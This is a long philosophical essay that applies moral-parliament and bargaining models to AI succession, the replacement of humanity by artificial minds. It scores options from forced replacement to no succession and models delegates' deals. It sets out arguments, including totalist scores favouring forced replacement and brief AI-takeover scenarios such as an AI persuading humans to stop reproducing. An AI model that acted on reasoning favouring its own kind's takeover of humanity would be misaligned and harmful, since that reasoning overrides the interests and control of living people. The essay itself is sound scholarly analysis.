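# What moral parliaments and bargaining models say about replacing humanity with AI

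## What does it mean to put AI succession to a moral parliament?

AI succession is the idea that artificial minds might take humanity's place. Some people think this would be good, or at least acceptable, while others think it would wrong the people now alive. Much of the disagreement is moral, and many people are unsure which moral theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts, and have proposed several ways to make decisions under it. One is the moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the decision-maker thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker does what they decide.

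### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. He assumes that people will one day be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to build them without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

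The moral part of Shiller's argument starts from a premise most readers already accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate. A different climate policy would lead to different people coming into existence, so the people who suffer in the hotter future would not have existed without our choice and cannot complain that it left them worse off. Shiller reasons that if the choice is still wrong, it must be wrong because we picked a future with less wellbeing over one with more. In that case, we have the same kind of reason to pick a future with much more wellbeing whenever we would have to give up comparatively little for it.

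His remaining premise is that land, energy and raw materials are finite, and that human lives need a lot of all three but fall well short of the best lives possible. He concludes that once artificial creatures can live much better on the same resources, the beneficent thing is to make our children artificial.

Shiller qualifies this conclusion. He rules out suicide and forcing the change on people who do not want it. Humanity would end through generational replacement or by "petering out", with each generation much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He would not bar anyone from having natural children, and he allows for a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. He also leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only the "good and decent" thing for the species to do.

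Shiller also notes that a sceptic could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever know we had made one, insist that human beings have some value that nothing else can replace, or hold that we owe future generations little. He calls the last position extreme and says few people have adopted it. Even if he is right, someone who finds that position 25% likely still has to decide what to do about it, and Shiller's paper gives her no method for that.

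### Who argues for succession now

The idea is older than Shiller's paper. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on a related proposal, traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. The idea now has organised advocates close to the companies that build AI.

Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, holds symposia called "Worthy Successor". Two drew press attention, the first at a San Francisco mansion in 2025 and the second at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. According to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella believes the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would gladly have it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. Sigal Samuel described the New York event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace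 humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the gathering that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The Greek news site in.gr, drawing on the Vox article, reported in *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026) that people connected with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Carson's presence shows that people could attend without agreeing with Faggella.

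Some better-known figures have made similar remarks. David A. Price named the camp the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay, as Landymore noted in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. According to excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025), Price asked Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Alberta, whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton, who compares AIs to children, replied that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a small program that starts up a larger one). Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many people thought he was endorsing replacement, though one ambiguous post is weak evidence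 of his considered view.

None of these reports measured how common the view is. *Why I am not a successionist* expresses the worry that a large fraction of people in AI safety would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI, but this is its writer's impression. Prominent people in the industry have also publicly rejected the idea. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in late 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in May that his company wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) sets that remark beside Altman's older hope that humans will merge with machines.

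What follows deals only with successors who are distinct from us, not with proposals for humans to merge with AI. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that talk of successionism hides how many technologists want biological humanity to give way to posthumans who are transformed versions of themselves. That may well be a fair complaint about the movement, but merging raises different questions about whether a person survives uploading.

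### Moral uncertainty and the favourite-theory rule

If you are deciding whether to order steak, you might be unsure about a fact, such as how the farm treated the animal. But if you knew everything about the farm and were still unsure whether eating meat is wrong, your uncertainty would be moral. Your credence in a claim is the probability you give it. In slides titled *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses the example of a diner with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong.

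Three moral theories matter most for AI succession. Totalism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. Person-affecting views hold that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone, so creating extra happy beings is not in itself an improvement. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing without consent, are wrong even when they bring about more good. A person could easily find all three plausible to some degree.

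The simplest way for her to decide is to act on the theory she thinks most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this rule My Favourite Theory and grant that it is easy to apply and spares her from comparing one theory's scale of value with another's. One of its two serious defects is that its verdict depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% in egoism, the view that each person should pursue her own interest. Egoism is her favourite theory, by 10% to 9%, so the rule has her do something she is 90% sure is wrong. The same problem can arise with AI succession. Under the rule, someone with 40% credence in totalism, 35% in a person-affecting view and 25% in deontology should act as a totalist. Suppose she then notices that her totalism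 comes in two versions, one that counts only pleasure and pain and one that also counts achievement, and has 20% credence in each. The person-affecting view becomes her favourite, and she may lose her reason to want AI successors, although she is exactly as confident in totalism as before. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, have proposed a way to settle which theories count as separate, but Newberry and Ord think it has problems of its own.

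The other defect is that the rule ignores stakes, meaning how much the difference between the options matters to each theory. Under the rule, Greaves's diner should order the steak even if the meal is only a small pleasure on the likelier view and a grave wrong on the other. Most people don't handle ordinary risks that way. They lock a bicycle even when it probably won't be stolen, because locking it takes a few seconds and losing it would be much worse.

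### Bostrom's proposal

One way to handle moral uncertainty is to average the theories' verdicts, weighted by the probability of each theory. Nick Bostrom gave two reasons to doubt this approach in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Many moral theories deny that one should always maximise an expected value, and even theories that rank outcomes by value may have no common unit. In Bostrom's example, an action raises total happiness by 5 units and lowers average happiness by 2, as creating a happy person might if that person were less happy than the people already alive. Someone unsure whether to maximise the total or the average has no obvious way to weigh the gain against the loss.

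So Bostrom, who was working on the problem with Toby Ord, suggested the parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result. With the credences in the example above, a parliament of 100 would have 40 totalists, 35 person-affecting delegates and 25 deontologists. Splitting the totalists into two parties would make no difference.

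He added a trick to prevent a bare majority from taking everything. The delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with every option's chance equal to its share of the ballots. In fact the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief gives 51 delegates a reason to make deals with the other 49, and the actual rule means the person whose parliament it is never has to gamble on a fringe option.

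Bargaining lets the parliament take account of how much is at stake for each theory. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of everyone's happiness. Her parliament would mostly tell her to pursue her own interests. But the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on matters they consider minor in return for something they consider vital, so she might give part of her income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) while otherwise living selfishly.

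Bostrom called the moral parliament "a kind of metaphor" that is roughly right but somewhat underdetermined. Greaves points out that it doesn't specify exactly how the delegates bargain and vote. To fill this gap, Newberry and Ord propose a voting rule close to Bostrom's lottery, and Greaves tries a bargaining formula from economics.

Newberry and Ord ask which option is "appropriate" for an agent given her credences in different moral theories. They avoid the word "ought" because philosophers dispute whether it applies here. If a parliament rejects AI succession, that does not show that totalism is false. Two people's parliaments can also disagree without either person having made a mistake, since they may have started from different credences. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, think this makes the exercise pointless because one ought to do what the true moral theory requires,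 whatever one believes. Greaves replies that this gives too little guidance, and it is hard to see how a person who does not know which theory is true could use it.

### Four options

Delegates need options to vote on, and "may AI replace humanity?" is too vague to be one. Even Faggella distinguishes among successions. The running order of his January 2026 interview with Robert Wright for Nonzero has one segment on the varieties of succession and another on scenarios to avoid. Four options cover most of what people disagree about:

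- Forced replacement: AI takes humanity's place by killing or displacing living people without their consent.
- Peaceful succession: living people complete good lives, nobody is coerced, and AI minds inherit the future.
- Divided future: humanity continues in its own region with ample resources, and AI minds receive most of the rest.
- No succession: humanity keeps control for good and AI minds inherit nothing.

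A single yes-or-no vote would treat these outcomes as one. Forced replacement and peaceful succession might lead to the same AI civilisation after a thousand years, so a totalist could see little difference between them, while a deontologist who condemns the killing in forced replacement might find nothing to forbid in peaceful succession. People who seem to agree can also be talking about different outcomes. Shiller defends peaceful succession and disclaims force, whereas Price's question to Sutton was about AIs that decide to wipe us out, which is forced replacement. Shiller's token human communities somewhat resemble a divided future, but he would keep people only in "trivial numbers", and a divided future gives them plenty.

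Some possibilities fit none of the four neatly. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, whose proposal prompted *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, want AI successors ready in case a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone, so their AIs would succeed humans without having displaced them. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a Harvard lecture by a writer at OpenAI who was speaking for himself, describes a drift in which firms hand one decision after another to machines because those that don't lose out to competitors. Human primacy then ends without anyone having chosen to end it. A parliament can advise a person on whether to resist such a drift, but only once she has some idea which option it leads to.

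All four options also assume that the AI minds are conscious and would live well if they inherited anything. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* points out that few of us would want many extra years of life as a completely unaware sleepwalker, even one with an extraordinary talent for chess. If the successors feel nothing, it is likewise unclear what a future full of them is worth. Whether machines can be conscious is a question about minds rather than morality, so no delegates represent views on it.

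Newberry and Ord set out their model in general terms and illustrate it with a restaurant order. Greaves does the same with meat-eating, a charity budget and a choice that combines killing with donating. Neither gives figures for AI succession, so the credences and scores for the four options below are assumptions, chosen to show how each rule works and where its recommendation changes. Readers who find them implausible can substitute others.

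## What does each delegate want, and how much does the question matter to it?

Before the delegates can vote or bargain, each has to know which of the four options she prefers and how strongly. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it, written as a number on that theory's own scale. These numbers mean little without the arguments behind them, and the totalists have the most straightforward argument.

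### The totalists

Totalists value wellbeing equally, whoever has it. If artificial minds could get much more of it than humans could from the same land, energy and materials, totalists should want artificial minds to have most of those resources.

Shiller mostly takes the factual claim for granted. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) defend it in detail in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Bostrom also proposed the moral parliament). They list nine ways in which a digital mind might do better than a human. Copying software takes almost no time, whereas producing a baby takes nine months. Digital minds may also take fewer resources to sustain. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. And a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, fitting thousands of years of experience into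 one calendar year.

They also think digital minds could feel better than we do. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it nearly as much. Natural selection has therefore probably made our worst pains more intense than any of our pleasures, and designers of digital minds could avoid that imbalance. The argument needs only one of its nine routes to work, so it doesn't depend on pleasure. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in getting what one wants can imagine a mind with a wish that is very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers refuse to count wishes that silly, but digital minds might also have more of other goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.

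The future could also hold a very large number of people. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) collects figures that longtermists (people who give the far future great weight in present decisions) often cite. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that about 500 trillion people will live if humans stay on Earth for another ten million years at a constant population. If digital people spread through the universe, there could be at least 10^58 of them. Torres does not endorse the reasoning that longtermists build on these numbers, but a totalist has to take the numbers seriously. The eight billion people alive today are less than one part in 10^48 of the larger figure.

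Totalists therefore care far more about who inherits the future than about how the transition happens. They would count eight billion early deaths as a horrible loss, but a tiny one compared with the difference in value between a universe full of very happy minds and a universe without them.

The weakest assumption is probably that the successors would live well. Shulman and Bostrom themselves describe how even conscious successors could live badly. Anyone who can pay for the hardware can copy a digital worker, so competition could push its wages down to the cost of running it, and owners might routinely delete each mind when a more profitable edition came out. A totalist would have to ask whether the many short lives in that future were good.

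### The person-affecting delegates

The person-affecting delegates ask whom an outcome would be worse for. They hold that someone who never exists is not badly off, because there is no such person. The number of happy beings in a future, even 10^58 of them, therefore doesn't in itself make that future better or worse. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people."

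On this view, forced replacement is a catastrophe because it deprives eight billion people of the rest of their lives. Peaceful succession is almost harmless, because children who are never born lose nothing. The delegates also have no reason to want AI successors for the successors' own sake, so once living people are safe, the question matters little to them.

The main remaining concern is how the last generation would feel. Torres notes that people comfort each other in hard times by saying it isn't the end of the world, and that this wouldn't work if humanity were ending. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks many of us would become despondent and lose interest in much of what we value if we knew that humanity was about to end. Shiller promises the last humans the company of artificial progeny, which might well help, but nobody has been able to test this.

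T. M. Scanlon, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have all said that people cannot have an interest in coming into existence. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) object to this in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If merely possible people can have a claim to exist, then presumably merely possible AI minds can too, and the person-affecting delegates would have to move some way towards the totalists.

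Delegates with a strict person-affecting view might have to change their position. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion Shiller expects his readers to reject. Most people who like the person-affecting view hold a weaker version, in which existing people get extra weight but others count for something. On that version, the prospect of 10^58 happy minds could matter a good deal.

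The view's verdicts also depend on whether the AI minds exist yet. Not creating them wrongs nobody, but once they exist, things can go worse for them, and a person-affecting delegate must count their interests alongside ours. A delegate could therefore consistently oppose building them and later, if they are built anyway, defend their share of the resources. The scores below assume that the AI minds do not exist yet.

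### The deontologists

Deontologists condemn forced replacement because it kills or displaces people without their consent, however large the resulting future would be. A totalist who cites 10^58 future lives does not rebut this, because the objection does not depend on the killing lowering total value.

The same reasoning applies to property. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many deontologists think it admirable but optional to give your own possessions to someone who would benefit more, and wrong to give away other people's. So the deontologists will examine whether a supposedly peaceful succession is voluntary. Couples are within their rights to decide not to have children, but a government would violate people's rights if it took all their farmland to build data centres, even if it let them all die of old age.

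Suppose the consent is real. Deontologists then divide over whether anything is left to object to.

Some deontologists object only to harms to the living. Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological traumas. She then applies contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and concludes that only the last two reasons count. If a principle permitting extinction did no involuntary harm to people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject it. A deontologist who holds this view would neither object to peaceful succession nor particularly favour it.

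Other deontologists add a duty to keep humanity going. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, separates two reasons for thinking that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. One is the number of good lives that might still come. A totalist can accept this reason and still welcome AI successors, since their lives would count too. The other is that we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Frick (2017) develops this second reason in *On the survival of humanity*, arguing that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity. Similarly, someone who loves an old cathedral wouldn't agree to demolish it just because a better one could be built on the site. Not every deontologist has to accept Frick's argument, but it is a good foundation for the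 extra duty, because creating happier successors would not fulfill a duty to sustain humanity.

Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that views like Frick's are mistaken. He thinks that giving humanity's existence a value beyond the welfare of future lives inevitably leads to conflicts, however attractive the idea looks at first.

It is also unclear what the duty requires us to preserve. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, think humanity is just all the humans now living. They seem to have in mind something more like a corporate entity, independent of its members. A university, for example, can survive the departure of all its students and professors. If humanity is like that, AI minds brought up in human culture might be able to carry it on, and peaceful succession would then not break the duty. Some writers already define humanity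 in ways that could include such successors. Torres quotes Bostrom defining it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves and William MacAskill extending "human" to non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. So two people can agree that we must prevent human extinction but disagree about whether peaceful succession would count as extinction.

### Which objections survive a peaceful ending

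Torres sorts these views by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. People who hold equivalence views think extinction would be bad only in this way. People who hold further-loss views think Being Extinct would also be bad, and pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than humanity continuing to exist.

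To separate these views, Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that uses good arguments to convince everyone that having children is wrong. People freely stop, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists, including Torres with some qualifications, presumably have no objection. Further-loss theorists are appalled. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Most pro-extinctionists would be pleased. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's motto, for example, is "May we live long and die out". But they would be horrified if the AI used drones and pathogens instead, since nearly all of them condemn killing.

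The person-affecting delegates and the harm-only deontologists hold equivalence views, so a peaceful ending removes their main objection. Further-loss theorists keep theirs, but Torres mostly considers an AI that leaves nothing of moral value behind, whereas the four options assume successors who are conscious and live well. With such successors, it seems much less certain that several of the further losses would occur.

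Replacing humanity with AI would not mean a loss of future wellbeing, since the successors would have plenty. A totalist who shares Sidgwick's objection to an empty world therefore has no reason to extend it to a world full of AI successors. Torres notes in a footnote that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only our species, and totalism is the obvious example. Extinction might also leave projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, but able successors could presumably finish them. Hans Jonas argued that we must not destroy the possibility of human life because humans are the only creatures we know of who can take moral responsibility, so morality would disappear from the universe with us. This is about as strong a duty to continue as anyone has proposed, but it seems to lapse if AI minds can take moral responsibility too.

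If succession is peaceful, the main thing left for the deontologists to argue about is attachment to humanity itself. Scheffler writes that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and he lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would end with us. AI minds might sing and joke too, but someone who wants these human ways of life to continue may reasonably find no comfort in that, just as a speaker of a dying language is not consoled by the fact that Spanish is thriving. This view is close to Frick's position.

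### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026) argues against replacement in *Eigenism*. He makes wellbeing as central as totalism does but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He worries that utilitarian reasoning implies that we should replace ourselves with digital minds that are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy. He thinks this could happen without violence, if people stood by while economic forces eroded human influence.

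Hendrycks proposes weighting wellbeing by connection instead. An agent judges an outcome by multiplying each being's wellbeing, w, by that being's connectedness to the agent, c, and adding up the results. Connectedness measures how much of the agent's identity the other being carries, in the form of memories, values and shared history. A community's identity includes its laws, civic memory and mutual trust. If c is 1 for everybody, the formula is utilitarianism, and if it is 1 for oneself and 0 for everybody else, it is egoism. Hendrycks thinks the correct view lies between the two.

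He also favours a measure of connectedness that divides the credit for any piece of shared information among everyone who carries it. If a thousand beings know the same fact, each gets a thousandth of the credit. Suppose that a fraction g of a community's pattern is generic, such as a common language and widely known facts, and that strangers arrive who share only that part. However many come, their combined credit can never exceed g, so a trillion strangers add hardly more than a billion would.

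In Hendrycks's worked example, the newcomers are barely happy, and adding them makes things worse because they draw credit away from existing members who are doing better. But the successors Shiller has in mind are much happier than we are, so under the same formula, adding them is an improvement, though a limited one.

Replacing the community is harder to justify than adding to it, because its private memories and particular relationships would be lost. Suppose the original members carry the whole pattern between them and have wellbeing w, while their successors carry only a share g of it. The community's total is then w before replacement and g times the successors' wellbeing afterwards. Replacement raises the total only if the successors are more than 1/g times as well off as the people they replace. If g is 5%, that means more than twenty times as well off. This is a demanding test, but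 Shulman and Bostrom describe minds that might pass it. The test would also be easier for AI minds that had grown up among humans, because they would carry more of the pattern. So Hendrycks gives us a strong reason to be slow and careful, but a weaker guarantee against replacement than his heading "Shapley prevents replacement" suggests (the measure is named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley).

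Some readers will think the connectedness weighting is favouritism. It discounts distant human strangers as well as machines, although Hendrycks stresses that a low weight is not zero. Shulman and Bostrom ask a broader question, whether special privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. Hendrycks responds to the charge of bias by arguing that a parent who saves her own child from a fire instead of two strangers is not making a moral mistake.

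Eigenism would need its own seats because it doesn't fit any of the three delegations. Unlike totalists, its adherents don't count everyone's wellbeing equally. They can regard creating new beings as an improvement, which person-affecting delegates deny, and they judge acts by their consequences, which deontologists reject. They would probably prefer a divided future, or a slow mixing of humans and AI minds, to the other options.

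### Scores and credences

The illustrative scores below range from 0 for each theory's worst option to 1 for its best. The deontologists in the table accept the duty to keep humanity going.

| Delegates | Credence | Forced replacement | No succession | Peaceful succession | Divided future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalists | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Person-affecting | 20% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
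| Deontologists | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

These credences replace the 40/35/25 split in the earlier example. No theory has a majority. The two theories that disagree most about succession are equally likely, which leaves the person-affecting delegates in the middle.

A score of 1 can stand for different amounts of value in different rows. Whether the totalists' 1 is much bigger than the others is a difficult question that needs separate treatment. Within a row, the gaps between scores still show what each delegation cares about. If forced replacement is left out, the totalists' scores range from 0 to 0.95, while the other two delegations' scores all lie between 0.80 and 1.

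For the person-affecting delegates, forced replacement scores 0 because it takes the most from living people. A follower of Epicurus, who thought death does not harm the person who dies, could dispute this if the killing were instant and painless. A divided future scores 1 because the living keep their lives, can have children if they want them, and enjoy the wealth that AI minds produce. Peaceful succession scores 0.95 because the last generation would be sad. No succession scores 0.80 on the assumption that humans who keep control permanently must hold back the most capable AI, and so miss out on some of the wealth and medicine it would have brought.

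That 0.80 is open to dispute. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that, from an ordinary human perspective, giving humans all resources is best and giving them 0.01% is perhaps 90% as good or better. They assume that digital minds have already made the world rich. If humans could have those riches and also keep control, the no-succession option would deserve a 1 and the divided future a lower score.

The deontologists give forced replacement 0 because it consists of killing and coercion on the largest possible scale. An absolutist would object to any number here, since she thinks no finite scale can express how wrong it is. The deontologists give "no succession" a 1 because nobody dies and humanity goes on. If AI minds already existed, shutting them out might wrong them, and this score would fall. A divided future meets the duty to keep humanity going, but loses 0.05 because the present generation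 gives away resources that later humans might have wanted, and because the bargain might not hold. Shulman and Bostrom think stopping one side from trampling the other later is harder than describing a future in which both do well.

The deontologists give peaceful succession 0.80 because it breaks the duty to continue without killing anyone, and most of them consider failing to preserve something much less serious than murder. Jonas would surely have scored it lower. If AI minds can carry humanity on, the score should be higher. Deontologists who object only to harming living people would score the options 0, 1, 1 and 1, and would have no reason to resist peaceful succession. The table uses the stricter version because otherwise no delegate would rank "no succession" first, as many people do.

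The totalists give no succession a 0 because, at least if humans stay on Earth, Sagan's 500 trillion lives are negligible beside the longtermists' 10^58. Their 0.90 for a divided future corresponds to humans permanently keeping about a tenth of all resources and producing very little wellbeing with it by AI standards. A tenth is a large share. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that if humans kept only 0.01%, a total utilitarian would find the outcome about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Anyone who thinks humans could live amply on less than a tenth would have reason to raise the 0.90.

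The most doubtful number in the table is the gap between the totalists' 1 for forced replacement and their 0.95 for peaceful succession. The argument for a gap is that peaceful succession causes delay, because living people would go on using resources for perhaps another century. Torres gives the longtermists' estimate that the Milky Way could support 10^45 digital people per century, so a century's delay would lose about one part in 10^13 of the total. Those 10^45 lives far outnumber the eight billion that force would cut short, so a consistent totalist might prefer force, but the loss is far too small a share of the total to justify a gap of 0.05. There may not even be a delay, since AI minds could settle other star systems while the last humans grew old on Earth.

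The order could also be wrong, because the four options assume that the successors live equally good lives however they came to power, and a sensible totalist might reject that assumption. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* points out that in the standard scenarios of AI takeover, the AI is typically an unconscious system pursuing a badly specified goal, and there is little reason to expect it to be a worthy successor. A totalist who agreed would value forced replacement at close to 0, and all three delegations would then oppose it.

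The 0.05 gap stays in the table because it makes the test harder by giving 40% of the parliament a far stronger preference for force than the longtermists' own figures can justify.

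## What does proportional voting recommend?

The scores measure what each delegation stands to gain or lose, but a parliament also needs a way to decide. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote for one option, and a lottery picks the winner. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so 12 votes out of 100 give it a 12% chance.

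Drawing one ballot at random would produce the same chances. Voting theorists call this method Random Dictator. Newberry and Ord avoid the name because their delegates bargain first, so the winning ballot may well be for a compromise rather than one voter's favourite.

They also keep Bostrom's trick, so only the delegates believe in the lottery, and the option with the most votes wins.

The imagined lottery protects even very small minorities. Other delegates have reason to make concessions to a group of five, because its votes carry a 5% chance of an outcome they might hate.

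Newberry and Ord illustrate this with a diner called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that all animals count, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. Few delegates like the curry best, but no delegate strongly objects to it. Most would strongly object to the pork, and the delegates who care about clams would object to the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry.

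### Forced replacement or no succession

Suppose first that the parliament has only two options, forced replacement and no succession. The 40 totalists vote for forced replacement, and the 20 person-affecting delegates and 40 deontologists vote against it. The two sides have nothing to negotiate about, because whatever helps one hurts the other. If the parliament actually held a lottery, forced replacement would have a 40% chance of winning.

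Newberry and Ord concede that their lottery might look less attractive after the draw if it picked an option that almost everyone had rejected. A lottery over replacing humanity looks terrible beforehand as well. Even someone with only 1% credence in totalism would accept a 1% chance of forced replacement. If the replacement killed all eight billion of us, that would be 80 million deaths in expectation. Plurality voting avoids the gamble, and "no succession" wins by 60 votes to 40.

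However, plurality counting also brings back the 50% threshold that Bostrom wanted to remove. The parliament is certain to keep humans in control at 49% credence in totalism and certain to replace them by force at 51%. The delegates' belief in a lottery makes no difference, because no compromise is available.

A harder case comes from *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion aimed at making Bostrom's idea precise. Suppose option A is vastly worse than option B according to one theory, but a tiny bit better according to a slightly more probable theory. If this is the only decision, A wins. One contributor called this result "pretty terrible".

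AI succession is an even starker example. Suppose the parliament must choose between forced replacement and peaceful succession, and totalism has 51% credence. The totalists would lose almost nothing by sparing the living, but they would still vote for force, and their majority would carry the vote.

The natural reply is that the totalists should be willing to trade away such a weak preference. The other 49 delegates would give up a great deal to prevent a massacre, and the totalists would accept almost anything in return, such as a slightly larger share of a distant galaxy for AI minds. But the delegates can only make this trade if the parliament has other issues to vote on. Another contributor to the discussion suggested adding dummy bills that would never take effect, so that a minority always had something to trade, though he admitted that this was "quite ugly".

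Some experimental evidence suggests that votes are more sensitive to stakes when voters have later decisions to vote on. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained software agents on simple versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Each agent contained one program representing utilitarianism and another representing a deontological theory that counts only harms the agent causes. Both programs had the same budget of votes, and the researchers weighted each program's votes by the credence given to its theory. The agent took the action with the highest weighted vote total.

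With a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track. Both programs used their whole budgets, since there was no later vote to save for. With two trolley problems in a row and an unknown number of people at risk in the second, each program used less of its budget on the first problem when little was at stake there according to its theory, and the outcome began to depend on the stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman's programs could not negotiate and did not face a lottery, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Newberry and Ord's method.

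### Four options

The parliament does much better with all four options. If the delegates made no deals, the totalists would vote for forced replacement, the person-affecting delegates for a divided future, and the deontologists for no succession. A lottery would then give these options chances of 40%, 20% and 40%.

We calculate this lottery's value to a delegation by multiplying each option's chance by the delegation's score for it and adding the results. For the totalists, that is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.58.

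| Delegates | Lottery without a deal | Peaceful succession | Divided future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalists (40) | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Person-affecting (20) | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Deontologists (40) | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The lottery is bad for everyone, because each of the big delegations faces a 40% chance of its worst outcome. Every delegation would prefer either a divided future or peaceful succession to the lottery. The totalists like peaceful succession slightly better, but the other two delegations prefer a divided future and outvote them 60 to 40.

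The recommendation still depends on the credences, but crossing the 50% mark has a much milder effect than it did with two options. If credence in totalism rose to 51%, the totalists could choose between the two deals, and the parliament would switch from a divided future to peaceful succession. Force would become possible again only if totalists had enough seats to prefer the lottery to a deal. If the remaining credence stays split two to one between deontology and the person-affecting view, totalists would refuse a divided future once credence in totalism passed about 86%, and peaceful succession once it passed about 93%. These thresholds depend on the exaggerated gap of 0.05 between force and peaceful succession. With the tiny gap that the longtermists' figures imply, totalists would accept peaceful succession unless credence in totalism were almost 100%.

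*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a similar deal, in a moral parliament that an AI could simulate to avoid committing itself to one set of values. In its example, 40% of the delegates are utilitarians who might want to replace humans, and 30% are Kantians who adamantly oppose this but don't care about improving human wellbeing. The utilitarians agree not to replace humans as long as human wellbeing is maximised.

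The logic is sound, but totalists probably wouldn't accept that particular deal. They give the option of no succession a 0 because human wellbeing is negligible beside what AI minds could have, so they would also want AI minds to get a large share of the resources, which a divided future provides.

### Would the delegates keep their word?

A deal is good for everyone only if the delegates stick to it. If they all promise to vote for a divided future, a totalist who secretly votes for forced replacement moves one percentage point of probability from an option she scores at 0.90 to one she scores at 1. She gains a little, and so does a deontologist who secretly votes for no succession. The table below shows what happens if whole delegations cheat while the person-affecting delegates keep voting for a divided future. Each cell gives the totalists' expected score first and the deontologists'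 second.

| | Deontologists keep the deal | Deontologists break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Totalists keep the deal** | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.54, 0.97 |
| **Totalists break it** | 0.94, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.59 |

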